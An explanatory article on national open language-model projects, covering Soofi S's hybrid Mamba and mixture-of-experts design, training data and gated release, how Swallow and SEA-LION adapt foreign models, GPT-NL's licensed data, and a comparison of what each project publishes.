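Soofi S is meant for firms and public bodies that want to run a model on their own machines, for example to analyse technical and regulatory documents or write code. Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS, who leads the technical work, says the consortium did not intend it as another general-purpose chatbot. Fraunhofer IIS is looking for industrial partners to help extend the work to technical drawings, 3D models and sensor readings.

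### Mamba layers and the size of the cache

Most language models rely on attention layers, which let each new token draw on every earlier one. An attention layer computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. To help predict the next token, it compares the current token with all the earlier keys and combines the values whose keys match best. The software stores the keys and values in memory to avoid recomputing them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the text, and the chip has to read all of it for every token it writes. With long documents and many simultaneous users, the reading can take longer than the calculation.

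Soofi S has 52 layers, and only six of them use attention. Another 23 are Mamba-2 layers, which keep a running summary of the text. In simplified form, a Mamba layer does two calculations for each token:

hₜ = Aₜ · hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ · xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ

Here xₜ is the layer's input for the token at position t, hₜ is the summary up to that point, and yₜ is the output. Aₜ and Bₜ depend on the token, so some tokens change the summary a lot and others hardly at all. The summary stays the same size as the text grows, so it cannot hold every detail of a long text, but the six attention layers can still look up earlier words exactly.

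The remaining 23 layers hold the mixture of experts. Each contains 128 small networks, called experts, and a router picks six of them for each token. Two more experts run for every token. As a result, only about 3.2 billion of the model's weights are active at once.

The published design shows how much memory the cache needs. Each of the six attention layers stores two keys and two values per token, each with 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes:

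6 layers × (2 keys + 2 values) × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 6,144 bytes per token

A request of 40,000 tokens therefore needs about 0.25 gigabytes of cache, and 32 such requests need about eight. Droste and colleagues calculate that the dense models in their comparison need 11 to 53 times as much, or roughly 90 to 420 gigabytes for the 32 requests. They call the cache of Soofi S "near-constant", although it grows in proportion to the text. A single request of a million tokens would need about 6.1 gigabytes. The growth is slow enough that one chip can hold the weights and many long requests at once.

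The team measured writing speed on one NVIDIA B200 chip with 32 requests at a time. It timed the writing of 1,024 tokens, leaving out the time needed to read the prompts and write the first token. Soofi S wrote about 4,300 tokens per second with either 4,000 or 256,000 tokens of context, but slowed by up to a third at some lengths in between. With 40,000 tokens of context, it was nine times as fast as Ministral 3 14B, a dense model from the French company Mistral. With 32 prompts of 256,000 tokens each, users would wait more than six minutes for the first token from Soofi S, compared with 34 minutes for Ministral.

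Soofi S processes long texts quickly but does not always use them well. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) describes a test in which models have to find the most frequent words in a text. Beyond 32,000 tokens, Soofi S got about 3 per cent right. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same layers, got 60 to 64 per cent, so the architecture cannot be the cause. The Soofi team blames the model's training data, which contained many long documents but no synthetic exercises in extracting information from them. The two models did about equally well on the other twelve tasks in the benchmark.

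### Twenty-seven trillion tokens, with extra German

The team trained Soofi S on 26.7 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Prelude or LLM-jp-4. It used about 20 trillion of varied text at a high learning rate, then about 6.6 trillion of better text during annealing, and finally 0.1 trillion of long documents. The mix changed between the first two phases:

| Kind of text | First phase, per cent | Annealing, per cent |
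|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 50.3 | 36.4 |
| Academic texts and encyclopedias | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Code | 14.6 | 16.4 |
| Reasoning | 10.4 | 11.8 |
| Mathematics | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Example tasks with answers | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| German | 7.2 | 15.3 |

The team started from NVIDIA's recipe for Nemotron 3 Nano, which gives only about 5 per cent of the training data to all languages other than English. Of the tokens the team's own model processed, about 2.4 trillion, or 9 per cent, were German. That is more than Prelude's developers used for all their languages other than English combined. The share is still small for a model built for German, but the team had trouble finding even this much good German text.

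The team stretched its supply of German text in three ways. It took the German pages in HPLT, the multilingual web collection that OpenEuroLLM also used, kept only the tenth that scored highest for educational value, and went through them 8.4 times in the first phase. For annealing, it switched to a newer HPLT release so that the model would train on pages it had not seen. It also added machine-translated text, including step-by-step reasoning, the MultiSynt/MT translations that went into Prelude, and a German version of ClimbMix, a selection of English web text.

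The team also paid to license an archive of 193 million articles from Genios, a German press database. The articles were published between 2010 and 2025 in 916 newspapers and trade publications. This is probably the most distinctive part of the corpus, because web crawls contain little of the trade press, which a model for industry should be trained on. No other project described so far bought news text on this scale, though LLM-jp had one news source that it could use only for training.

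The length of the training drew criticism. DeepMind's 2022 estimates, which also guided the first LLM-jp model, put the best amount of training data at about 20 tokens per parameter. Soofi S processed more than 800 per parameter, and more than 8,000 per active parameter. The Decoder quotes critics who called the model heavily overtrained, and Fromm's reply that the old rules do not carry over to mixtures of experts, because the experts benefit from seeing the same documents again. A simpler defence is that DeepMind's estimates were for getting the best model from a fixed amount of training, and left out the cost of running it afterwards. A company that runs a model every day may gain from a small one that was trained for a long time. Nobody has tested whether the consortium could have made a better model by using the same computing time to train one with more active parameters.

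### What comes from NVIDIA

Droste and colleagues say they reused the architecture of Nemotron 3 Nano without modification. They give three reasons. The common programs for running language models already support the design, so users can run Soofi S without special software. The design is also fast with long texts. And because the two models have the same layers, the team can compare them to see what its own data recipe changed. According to Fraunhofer IIS, the published design allowed the consortium to train a strong model within a few months, and the partners are researching their own architectures.

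The training software, Megatron-Bridge, is also NVIDIA's. The consortium has its own open-source training program, but adapting it to the new architecture would have repeated work NVIDIA had already done. The team counted its tokens with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 tokenizer, so Soofi S presumably uses the same vocabulary. EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM built their own tokenizers to suit European languages.

NVIDIA's largest contribution was text. Adding up the figures that Droste and colleagues give for the first phase:

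| NVIDIA dataset family | Trillion tokens, counting repetitions |
|---|---|
| Web pages (Nemotron-CC) | 11.6 |
| Code | 3.4 |
| Example tasks with answers | 1.6 |
| Science and reasoning | 1.4 |
| Mathematics from the web | 1.1 |
| Total | about 19 |

NVIDIA's releases made up more than four fifths of the 23 trillion tokens in the pool for that phase. Some of the German text also derives from NVIDIA's data, since MultiSynt/MT consists of translated Nemotron-CC pages. Much of the NVIDIA material is synthetic, such as web pages that a language model has rewritten or turned into questions and answers. LLM-jp would have checked which models wrote this material before using it.

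The consortium trained the weights from scratch, chose the proportions of the data mix and supplied the German-language data. It can keep using NVIDIA's published design and data whatever NVIDIA does next. But the German contribution to Soofi S lies mainly in the data recipe and the training run. The report's summary describes the model as "built end to end" in Germany, which fits where the training took place better than where the design and data came from.

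### Renting Deutsche Telekom's cloud

Leibniz University Hannover, the home of L3S, awarded the contract for computing time to Deutsche Telekom. TelecomDrive reported that the contract was worth "tens of millions". The ministry's grant for the whole project was about 20 million euros, so either the contract used most of the grant or it had other funding as well.

Telekom's subsidiary T-Systems runs the Industrial AI Cloud, a data centre in Munich that Telekom built with NVIDIA and opened in February 2026. It has more than 10,000 GPUs. Deutsche Telekom (2025) promised to reserve about 130 machines, with over 1,000 GPUs in total, exclusively for Soofi from March. This meant the consortium did not have to apply and queue for time on public supercomputers. Training ran from 24 March to 13 May.

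The training run used up to 512 B200 chips and about 253,000 GPU hours. Over 50 days, that averages about 210 chips, a fifth of the reservation. Experiments, post-training and other models may have used the rest. At $2 per GPU hour, the rate assumed for Olmo 3, the run would have cost about $500,000, and even twice that would be a small part of the contract. The cost is low because, with this architecture, training only has to update the weights that each token activates. Apertus 70B, a dense model, took about 6 million GPU hours on older chips to train on little more than half as many tokens.

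Droste and colleagues count the location as part of the model's sovereignty, since the run took place in Germany under European rules for operations and data protection. They also mention that the data centre runs entirely on renewable energy, takes its cooling water from the Eisbach, a stream in Munich, and passes its waste heat to the surrounding district. The model's Hugging Face page does not yet give an emissions figure.

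### How open Soofi S is

The documentation is very good. For each phase, the consortium lists every data source with its token count, number of repetitions and share of the mix, along with the sources it considered and rejected. The report gives the learning rates and the exact point where each phase ended. It also describes a final training stage whose checkpoints the team discarded because they brought no clear gain, and it links to the training logs and the scripts for assembling the corpus.

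Droste and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot obtain the Genios archive. They calculate that it made up 1.3 per cent of the first phase and that anyone could rebuild about 99 per cent of the whole mix. The gap is larger for German, because Genios supplied about 18 per cent of the German text in the first phase and roughly a tenth of the German text overall.

The model's release status was much less clear, partly because the partners contradicted one another. Fraunhofer IIS wrote in *Soofi S 30B-A3B* (2026) that the consortium had released the weights, full training documentation and code under open licences. On the web page that accompanies *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, the consortium also wrote that all artifacts "are released under permissive licenses", but that downloads were gated during a beta phase and users had to accept access conditions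 first. In July, Soofi said on its website that there had been no general release for direct use. Companies that wanted to try the model had to email a description of their business, their field and a possible use.

The consortium had also not settled the licence terms when The Decoder first reported on the model on 13 July. In late August, according to the base model's description on Hugging Face, a permissive licence was still to come and the model was a beta preview for selected partners. The description included the sentence "It is not an open release." Several fields, including the one for quality standards, still read "TODO".

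Droste and colleagues argue that Soofi S meets the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI, which allows developers to describe data they cannot share. They are probably right about the data. But the definition also requires terms that let anyone use, modify and share the model, and in the same passage the team writes only that it "will release" the weights under such terms. Until it does, Soofi S doesn't qualify. Soofi's partners used the word "open" before they had any licence, whereas LLM-jp had a licence, though a restrictive one, when it called its 172B model open.

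In the summer of 2026, Soofi disclosed what went into its model but restricted access to the model itself. Developers of ordinary open-weight models, such as Moonshot, do the opposite, letting anyone download the weights but disclosing little about the training text. Soofi's approach was more useful to researchers who study training data than to the companies the project was supposed to serve.

The consortium is delaying the general release because it wants to improve the model with its industrial partners first. Fraunhofer IIS says the general release will come after companies have tested the model and it has passed the necessary release checks, and that the developers will take feedback from the open-source community only after this phase. Caution is a good reason to delay a chat model that customers will rely on, but a weaker one for a base model, which has no safety training and which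 only developers would use.

Events in July also count against waiting. To familiarise the model with the format of tests, the team had included reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks in the training data. Soon after the report appeared, outside readers found reworded questions from the test set of GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, in the published dataset. GPQA has only one set of questions, which Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The team's software selected data by label, so it included the test questions. Three other benchmarks had the same problem, though the team had not used them to evaluate Soofi S.

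The developers had watched the model's scores throughout annealing without noticing anything unusual. Its result on the hardest GPQA questions rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 per cent, in line with its progress on other tests. The consortium removed GPQA from its evaluation and recalculated the averages for all models. It now checks its training data for overlap with test questions. Flores-Herr told The Decoder that the incident showed the value of openness. He has a point, since the public found the mistake after the selected beta partners had not, and it would probably have stayed hidden if the dataset had been private.

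The planned release date kept slipping. On 24 July the consortium expected to publish the instruct and reasoning versions under a permissive licence within weeks, and Deutschlandfunk's *Deutscher KI-Chatbot "Soofi" soll bald an den Start gehen* (2026) reported a similar timeline from DFKI five days later. Fraunhofer IIS then gave September as the planned date. On 7 September, Ermisch's *AI made in Germany* (2026) reported that the weights were publicly accessible but that the consortium was still preparing the general release. The consortium does not appear to have announced one since, so as of early December 2026, about six months after the model was announced, Soofi S is probably still a gated preview.

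### The 100-billion-parameter model

The ministry's funding period ended in July 2026 without the 100-billion-parameter model. The consortium never announced that it had dropped the aim, but it began to describe Soofi S as the basis for larger models. On 24 July, The Decoder reported that one of these, Soofi L, was already in training. The consortium has not disclosed its size.

Computing time was probably not the main obstacle to training a larger model. A mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion parameters, a tenth of them active, would need about three times as much computation per token as Soofi S. Training it on the same 27 trillion tokens would take roughly 800,000 GPU hours, or about a month on all the machines Telekom had reserved. A dense model of that size would have needed most of a year. The schedule left little room for either, since the cloud opened in February, the reservation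 started in March and the grant ran out in July. A first run with 30 billion parameters was safer for a team that had to deliver something by then. LLM-jp's failed runs had already shown the risk of starting with a very large model.

Soofi L may still reach the original size, but its future was uncertain in September. Ermisch reported that the consortium would concentrate on larger and more powerful base models "if the project is to be continued", which suggests that the project had not yet secured further funding.

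The German AI Association still coordinates the work for now through its Center for Sovereign AI, whose managing director, Jörg Bienert, co-founded the association. Fraunhofer IIS handles much of the post-training and evaluation, and the beta test runs within 8ra, which has more than 100 partners in its twelve member states. The consortium wants the final version of Soofi S to reason before it answers, as originally planned, though the model is less than a third of the planned size.

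## Adapting a foreign model or licensing the data: Swallow, SEA-LION and GPT-NL

Soofi's developers used NVIDIA's design and much of its training text but trained the weights themselves. Japan's Swallow and Singapore's SEA-LION instead start from a foreign company's trained model and train it further on their own languages. The Dutch project GPT-NL trains from scratch, and its developers licensed part of the text from news publishers. The data meets a strict standard of lawfulness, but outsiders cannot get all of it.

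### Continued pretraining

In continued pretraining, developers take a finished model and resume its pretraining on a new mix of text. Because the model has already learned grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge from trillions of tokens, it can learn about Japanese geography or Thai idioms from far fewer.

The main danger is forgetting. If every batch is Japanese, nothing keeps the weights close to values that also worked for English or code. Developers therefore mix in some of everything they want the model to retain. For the newest Swallow models, the quantity that training reduces is roughly

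Loss = 0.45 · L(Japanese web) + 0.20 · L(English web) + 0.20 · L(mathematics and code) + 0.15 · L(answers with reasoning)

Each L is the loss on one kind of text, and the numbers are shares of the training mix, taken from project leader Okazaki's slides on building reasoning models. A change to the weights that improved the model's Japanese but made it worse at code would raise the third term, and training on later batches would push the weights back.

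Developers also use lower learning rates when they adapt an existing model. In *SEA-LION*, Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵, about a thirty-fifth of the rate for Prelude, which started from random weights.

### Swallow

Two laboratories at the Institute of Science Tokyo develop Swallow with the research institute AIST. While LLM-jp trains Japanese models from scratch, the Swallow team has adapted models from Meta, Mistral, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba since December 2023. For its February 2026 releases, the team continued pretraining OpenAI's gpt-oss on 400 billion tokens and Alibaba's Qwen3 on 200 billion.

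Most of the Japanese text comes from the team's own web corpus. The team filtered 11.6 billion raw pages and removed duplicates, which left 69 million, or about 0.6 per cent.

The starting models already reasoned before answering, but the team found that ordinary continued pretraining destroyed this ability. Adding worked reasoning only in post-training did not fully restore it. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, 10 to 40 per cent of attempts then ended with the model repeating the same thought without answering. The team therefore added worked answers written by gpt-oss-120b to the continued pretraining data. Post-training then included reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

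The table shows the change from the company's own version to the adapted one. Swallow's local test is JamC-QA, a set of multiple-choice questions about Japan. For SEA-LION, the table uses the average score on SEA-HELM, a wider set of tests in Southeast Asian languages, so the two projects' gains are not comparable.

| Adapted model | Starting model from | Continued pretraining, tokens | Local test, points | English tests |
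|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS Swallow 20B | OpenAI | 400 billion | +13.0 | Some higher, some lower |
| GPT-OSS Swallow 120B | OpenAI | 400 billion | +11.4 | Some higher, some lower |
| Qwen3 Swallow 8B | Alibaba | 200 billion | +4.6 | Average no higher |
| Qwen3 Swallow 30B-A3B | Alibaba | 200 billion | +3.6 | Average lower |
| Qwen3 Swallow 32B | Alibaba | 200 billion | +3.9 | Many higher |
| Llama-SEA-LION v3 8B | Meta | 200 billion | +20.4 | Average +2.5 |
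| Gemma-SEA-LION v3 9B | Google | 200 billion | +14.0 | Average +6.6 |

The Swallow project's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) tracks the 8B model through each training stage. The model's knowledge of Japan and its translation improved during continued pretraining and barely changed afterwards, so the Japanese text used in that stage probably produced the gains. The gpt-oss models improved more, perhaps because they were trained on twice as many tokens or started with less knowledge of Japan.

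Results on English benchmarks were less predictable. According to the Swallow project's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026), the 120B model gained 15 points on AIME but lost 8.6 on the science benchmark GPQA. The team has not found the cause but suspects its test settings, which always pick the most likely next token.

### SEA-LION

AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops SEA-LION with funding from Singapore's National Research Foundation. For version 3, the team tested different data mixes in small runs of 10 billion tokens, then chose 55 per cent Southeast Asian languages, 25 per cent English and 20 per cent code. Continued pretraining alone raised the SEA-HELM average by 6 points over Meta's base model and 7 over Google's. Continued pretraining and post-training together raised it by 20 points over Meta's instruct model and 14 over Google's, so post-training mattered at least as much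 as continued pretraining.

That process included merging, which combines the corresponding weights of several models that share an ancestor. Training on better and worse answers had lowered the Llama version's average from 58.0 to 51.3. Merging the result with an earlier version and Meta's original raised the average to 61.8.

In Tamil, choosing a better foreign model raised scores more than adapting a weaker one. On the main language tasks, Llama 3.1 scored 15.4 before adaptation and 43.6 after it, while Google's Gemma 2 scored 52.3 before and 58.8 after. SEA-HELM covered only Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese at the time, so the gains for Lao, Khmer and Burmese, which have much less text, are unknown.

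For version 4, in late 2025, the team trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 500 billion tokens of new text, according to AI Singapore's *Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B-IT-NVFP4*. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* reports that Gemma had probably already been trained on the good public text in larger languages. In Indonesian, for example, text that was new to the model helped more than text it had already been trained on. So the more of the public web companies use to train their models, the less a team adapting those models can add from it.

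AI Singapore made the newest SEA-LION version, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* (May 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen3.6 by distillation and merging alone, without continued pretraining. Alibaba also supplied the teacher model for the distillation, a much larger Qwen model. AI Singapore warns that it has not aligned the model for safety.

AI Singapore has also adapted the 8B version of Apertus. *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT*, from February 2026, reports post-training on about 6.4 million examples, which the team published along with its tests. Since the Swiss had already documented the pretraining text, outsiders can examine the data used in both stages, which they cannot do for the SEA-LION versions based on Gemma or Qwen.

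### What adaptation costs

Ng and colleagues trained the Llama version for about six days and the Gemma version for about ten, using eight rented Amazon machines with eight NVIDIA H100 chips each. Post-training took another 1,024 GPU hours for the Llama version and 1,350 for the Gemma version. Excluding trial runs, the two versions took about 10,000 and 17,000 GPU hours in total, which would cost roughly 20,000 and 33,000 dollars at the two dollars an hour assumed for Olmo 3. The Gemma version trained on a fiftieth as many tokens as Prelude, a model of about the same size.

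By comparison, in a presentation, GPT-NL (2026) lists 88 H100 chips and about a month and a half for each of three passes through 540 billion tokens. That is about 290,000 GPU hours, or about $580,000, to train one model from scratch on a modest amount of text. The two models may differ in size, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain it.

However, 580,000 dollars is about 4 per cent of GPT-NL's budget of 13.5 million euros. The rest had to cover staff, data, legal work, experiments and testing, and a team adapting an existing model needs most of these too. GPT-NL has a team of about 25, while the SEA-LION paper has 31 authors. Adaptation saves a lot of computing, which matters most for large models, but it does not obviously require fewer people.

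### GPT-NL and permission for data

TNO, a Dutch research organisation, develops GPT-NL with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes. The Dutch economy ministry funds the project. TNO announced it in November 2023 in *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model*, and training began in June 2025.

The GPT-NL team requires the copyright holder's permission, either in a contract or through a permissive licence. This is stricter than the Apertus rule, which accepted any web page whose owner had not blocked AI crawlers. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper et al., 2026) explains that the team did not rely on such blocks because EU law lets owners opt out of text mining in any machine-readable form, not only through robots.txt, and no available tool finds all these forms reliably. The team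 therefore accepted web pages only if they carried a permissive licence, and checked that the licence applied to the text and not, for example, to the icons on the page.

The rule also excludes Wikipedia, whose licence requires derived works to carry the same terms. Courts have not settled whether a language model is a derived work. As a substitute, the team used a script to turn entries from Wikidata, a free database of facts, into Dutch sentences and had Microsoft's Phi-4 model rephrase them. The method can lose context. In the paper's example, King Willem-Alexander has the title Prince of Orange, which passed to his eldest daughter when he became king in 2013.

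The published corpus has 36 billion tokens of newly collected Dutch, about 207 billion of English, 232 billion of code and 48 billion of German and Danish. Some of the Dutch comes from archives and is more than a century old, and some is machine-translated YouTube speech. The team accepts that a model trained this way will have less general knowledge, and wants GPT-NL to interpret documents that users supply rather than answer from its training data.

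GPT-NL's modern Dutch prose came mainly from news publishers. In July 2025 TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) announced an agreement with their trade association, NDP Nieuwsmedia, which supplied 25 years of newspaper articles. Data suppliers receive part of GPT-NL's revenue and can join a Content Board that has a say in the project's future.

TNO's progress report *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) acknowledges that the team had to weaken its promise to let data suppliers withdraw at any time, because it cannot retrain the model for every request. If a publisher leaves, TNO either takes measures to keep the publisher's articles out of the model's answers or keeps paying until the next version.

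### Lawful data that nobody else can use

The publishers let GPT-NL train on their articles but not redistribute them, so the project publishes only a description of that text. The published corpus has about 523 billion tokens and the whole training set about 540 billion, which means the withheld part is probably a small share of the total. But if most of it is Dutch, it could be around a third of the Dutch text, and the most useful part for learning how people write today.

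Getting consent for training text therefore conflicts with publishing it. The Apertus team never asked website owners for consent, but anyone can rebuild its corpus. Outsiders cannot inspect the text that the GPT-NL team had to negotiate for. Permissively licensed text avoids this conflict, but there is too little of it in Dutch.

The agreements also affect how the weights are released. TNO called GPT-NL an open model in 2023, but its project page, *GPT‑NL*, now describes open source code and a "controlled licence" for the weights. TNO wants to know who uses the model so that it can tell them about changes, for instance after a supplier withdraws. It could not recall weights that anyone may download and copy. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) also attributes the licence to the terms of the subsidy, which require the project to recover its running costs.

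GPT-NL therefore falls outside the Open Source Initiative's definition because of its weights, regardless of its data. Control is part of GPT-NL's design, whereas Soofi's restrictions were meant to be temporary. The GPT-NL project has been more open about its legal reasoning. Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026) notes that the project published its full data protection assessment, and that the French privacy regulator adjusted its guidance in light of the project's experience. Other developers can use that work even without access to the model.

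As of early December 2026, GPT-NL does not appear to have released a public version. Selected organisations received a beta in February, and TNO was aiming for ten. In June, the national library (KB) counted four participating organisations, including TNO itself and the Forensic Institute, and expected a public launch at the end of the year. In November, TNO reported a newsroom trial with the publisher DPG Media.

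### Adapt or train from scratch

The argument for adapting a foreign model is that small languages lack enough text to teach a model general abilities, but those abilities carry over between languages. A government can let a foreign company pay for training on trillions of tokens and spend its own money on what that company neglected. Results from Swallow and SEA-LION support much of this argument. Swallow's models do better than the originals on questions about Japan, and SEA-LION's do better in Southeast Asian languages. Adapting them took a small fraction of the computing used to train the originals.

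Neither project trained a model from scratch on the same budget for comparison, so neither shows that an adapted model is better. The gains from adaptation also vary with the starting model, as the Tamil scores show, and will probably shrink as the companies' own models improve.

TNO's main objection to adapting an existing model is that it could inherit text of unclear origin, copyright risks or personal data, so it trained from scratch. Swallow's team can account for its own 400 billion tokens but not for the data OpenAI had already used to train gpt-oss, and careful filtering afterwards doesn't change this. The objection rules out gpt-oss and Qwen for a public body that has to show its training data was lawful. It is much weaker against Apertus, and AI Singapore's adaptation of that model shows that a country can have a model with known training data without paying for a full training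 run, as long as another country has paid for one.

A second objection is that suppliers decide what to release. OpenAI released only the post-trained version of gpt-oss, and Alibaba never released the base version of its 32B Qwen3 model. The Swallow team therefore had to start from post-trained models, which made it harder to preserve their reasoning. An adapted model can also be subject to more than one supplier's licence. The Swallow project's *Gemma-2-Llama Swallow* (2025) explains that the models it describes carry Google's terms because they are built on Gemma, and Meta's because Llama generated some of the code in their training data.

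But a supplier cannot take back weights that others have downloaded, and Swallow has changed suppliers several times while keeping its corpus and much of its method. In *Apertus and the Messy Case for AI Sovereignty* (2026), Hoeijmakers, a Dutch consultant, describes technically minded people mocking a Groningen project for fine-tuning Qwen and calling the result sovereignty. He sees their point but argues that it matters more whether a country can replace what it depends on. A country can replace a foreign model while several companies keep releasing strong weights. If they all stopped, a project that had only adapted such models would be left with its last version and no experience training a successor.

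Teams that adapt an existing model vary in how much practice they get at building one. Swallow's researchers built their own corpus, test suite and reinforcement learning recipe, and sped up their training by 20 per cent with lower-precision arithmetic. They have not had to keep a very large model stable while training it from random weights, which is where LLM-jp made its most expensive mistake. AI Singapore relied on Google's cloud and engineers for the Gemma-based SEA-LION version 4, and skipped pretraining for version 4.5. Adapting a model can therefore build expertise, but a project under pressure to release can skip most of the work that builds it.

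The two routes could be combined. A team adapting a foreign model most needs text that the model's original developer has never seen, and a licensed newspaper archive is a good source of it. Soofi's developers bought one for a model they trained themselves. The Dutch publishers might be harder to persuade if their articles were used to adapt a foreign company's model, since they complain that AI companies took their articles without asking.

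## What each project has published, compared item by item

GPT-NL and Soofi describe the newspaper articles they licensed but do not publish them. Other projects withhold different materials or have not finished releasing them, so models called "open" can differ considerably in what outsiders can check.

### The comparison

The table covers the five main projects and, for comparison, Olmo 3, the fully open American family, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's open-weight flagship. The Apertus column describes the first version, from 2025. "Not listed" means the item is missing from the project's own list of releases, and a question mark means its status is uncertain.

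| | Apertus | LLM-jp-4 | EuroLLM-22B | Prelude 9B | Soofi S | Olmo 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, base model only | Gated preview | Yes | Yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Yes | For two of three base models | Not listed | Yes | Selected ones promised | All | ? |
| Pretraining data | Rebuild scripts | Files and scripts, except about 6 per cent of the Japanese | Files for non-English web pages, description of the rest | Main phase published, final phase pending | Rebuild scripts, description of licensed news | Files | Not published |
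| Post-training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No tuned model yet | ? | Yes | ? |
| Code | Yes | Data, tuning and test scripts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? |
| Training logs | ? | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? |
| Evaluation results | Yes | Yes | Yes, with code | Yes, with code | Yes, with code | Yes | Some |
| Safety tests | Yes | Yes | None in the main report | None | ? | ? | At least on hacking |
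| Licence and access | Apache 2.0, plus a use policy | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Permissive licence promised | Apache 2.0 | Moonshot's own licence |

The projects differ most clearly in the pretraining data they have published. LLM-jp comes closest to Olmo 3, since its release list links to the main corpus, two corpora for mid-training and the scripts used to build the text. The EuroLLM team has released only the multilingual web pages from its pretraining data.

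OpenEuroLLM labels each intermediate checkpoint of Prelude with its training step, so researchers can calculate exactly how much text the model had been trained on by then. Each step processed 2,048 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 8.4 million tokens, so the checkpoint from step 124,800 had been trained on about 1.05 trillion. The training software saved a checkpoint every 2,400 steps, or about every 20 billion tokens.

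OpenEuroLLM publishes each checkpoint with the model's continuations of four short prompts in all 36 languages, 144 texts in total. One prompt is the usual opening of a fairy tale in that language. The texts are only a quick check that the model writes coherently, but a Finnish or Maltese speaker can read them in checkpoint order and see roughly when the model learned the language.

Training logs record the loss, speed and learning rate throughout a run. OpenEuroLLM and Soofi publish theirs through Weights & Biases, a commercial service for tracking experiments. Outsiders can use the logs to check an account of what went wrong, for example whether the loss jumped before a restart. LLM-jp uses the same service for its benchmark leaderboards, but its release list has no training logs. The list links to scripts for tuning a model but not to the pretraining program.

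Almost every project publishes scores, but outsiders cannot rerun all of the tests. *EuroLLM-22B* describes a method in which three other language models with public weights compare each answer with the correct one, and the team averages their verdicts. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat the marking with the published code. LLM-jp's safety scores came from GPT-5.4, a closed model that OpenAI can change or withdraw. Soofi has published its test code, but only people with access to the preview can run it on Soofi S.

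The projects have published less about safety tests than about anything else. The EuroLLM team tested instruction following, knowledge, science, mathematics, code and translation, but the main text of its report includes no safety tests. Some of what is known about the safety of an earlier EuroLLM model comes from the Apertus team, which tested it on HarmBench. OpenEuroLLM's announcement of Prelude gives no safety results and warns that the model never refuses a request, which is expected of a base model.

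OpenEuroLLM has not yet released the tuned version of Prelude. Besides its translated instruction data, it has published versions of five public collections marked "decontaminated", presumably because it removed benchmark questions from them. It has not said which of these it will use to tune Prelude.

### Tracing the German text

A practical way to test this documentation is to choose one language and look for how many of its tokens the model trained on, where they came from, and which filters they passed. German suits the test because four of the five teams deliberately trained on it.

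Soofi gives the fullest answer. Droste and colleagues list every German source with its size and the number of times the team used it. Grouped by type, in billions of tokens counting repetitions, the two main pools of text contained:

| German text | First phase | Annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages selected from HPLT | 512 | 291 |
| Text from PDF documents | 355 | 40 |
| Licensed newspapers and trade press (Genios) | 300 | 0 |
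| Machine-translated web pages | 234 | 571 |
| Openly licensed text (German Commons) | 155 | 0 |
| Translated or synthetic reasoning and exercises | 93 | 60 |
| Wikipedia | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 1,655 | 965 |

These are the amounts the team prepared. It trained on about 20 of the 23 trillion tokens in the first pool and went slightly more than once through the second. Because it shuffled all the sources evenly, the German text shrank or grew in proportion:

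First phase: 1,655 × 20.0 / 23.05 ≈ 1,440 billion

Annealing: 965 × 6.58 / 6.30 ≈ 1,010 billion

The total is about 2.4 trillion tokens, including a few billion from the long-document stage. Machine-translated and synthetic text made up about a fifth of the German in the first phase and nearly two thirds in annealing, when the falling learning rate settles what the model has learned. Over the whole run, it made up nearly two fifths. The headline share of German doesn't show this, but readers can calculate it from the tables published for Soofi S, which is a good argument for publishing them.

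The team also documented its filters and the trials behind them. It trained 12 small models on 100 billion tokens each, with the same English text but different German sources, and measured how many bits per byte each model needed to encode German test text, where fewer is better. The model trained on the chosen mixture needed 0.796, while one whose German came entirely from PDFs needed 0.851. Another trial used a different classifier to pick the best tenth of the web pages, and its result was marginally worse. Yet the team used that second classifier for the annealing phase, when it switched to a newer release of the web data. The difference was tiny and probably harmless, but outsiders can notice it only because the team published its trials.

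The published account of the training data is incomplete or inexact in three places. Droste and colleagues name only the ten largest of the 916 publications in the Genios archive, which supplied about a fifth of its articles. For annealing, the team used a pre-release version of the fourth HPLT collection, so the public version may differ. The token counts for the two main phases come from the descriptions of the individual datasets, whose makers used different tokenizers, and Droste and colleagues say these counts are approximate.

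The sources and filters for EuroLLM-22B's training data are clear, but the quantity is not. The German web pages came from RedPajama-Data-v2, a public collection whose makers had already removed duplicates. The team dropped pages to which a small statistical language model assigned a low probability, pages shorter than 200 characters, and any page containing "lorem ipsum", the word "javascript" or a curly bracket. These rules catch broken pages with little computation, but they must also remove some German programming tutorials. The team then deleted paragraphs with too many capitals, symbols or words without letters, and sorted the rest into three quality tiers.

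Additional German text came from translated sentence pairs, Wikipedia and, in the last phase, machine translations of synthetic textbook material. The main text of the report gives no total for German. Anyone can count the German pages in the published web dataset, but estimating the total also requires knowing how heavily the team sampled them.

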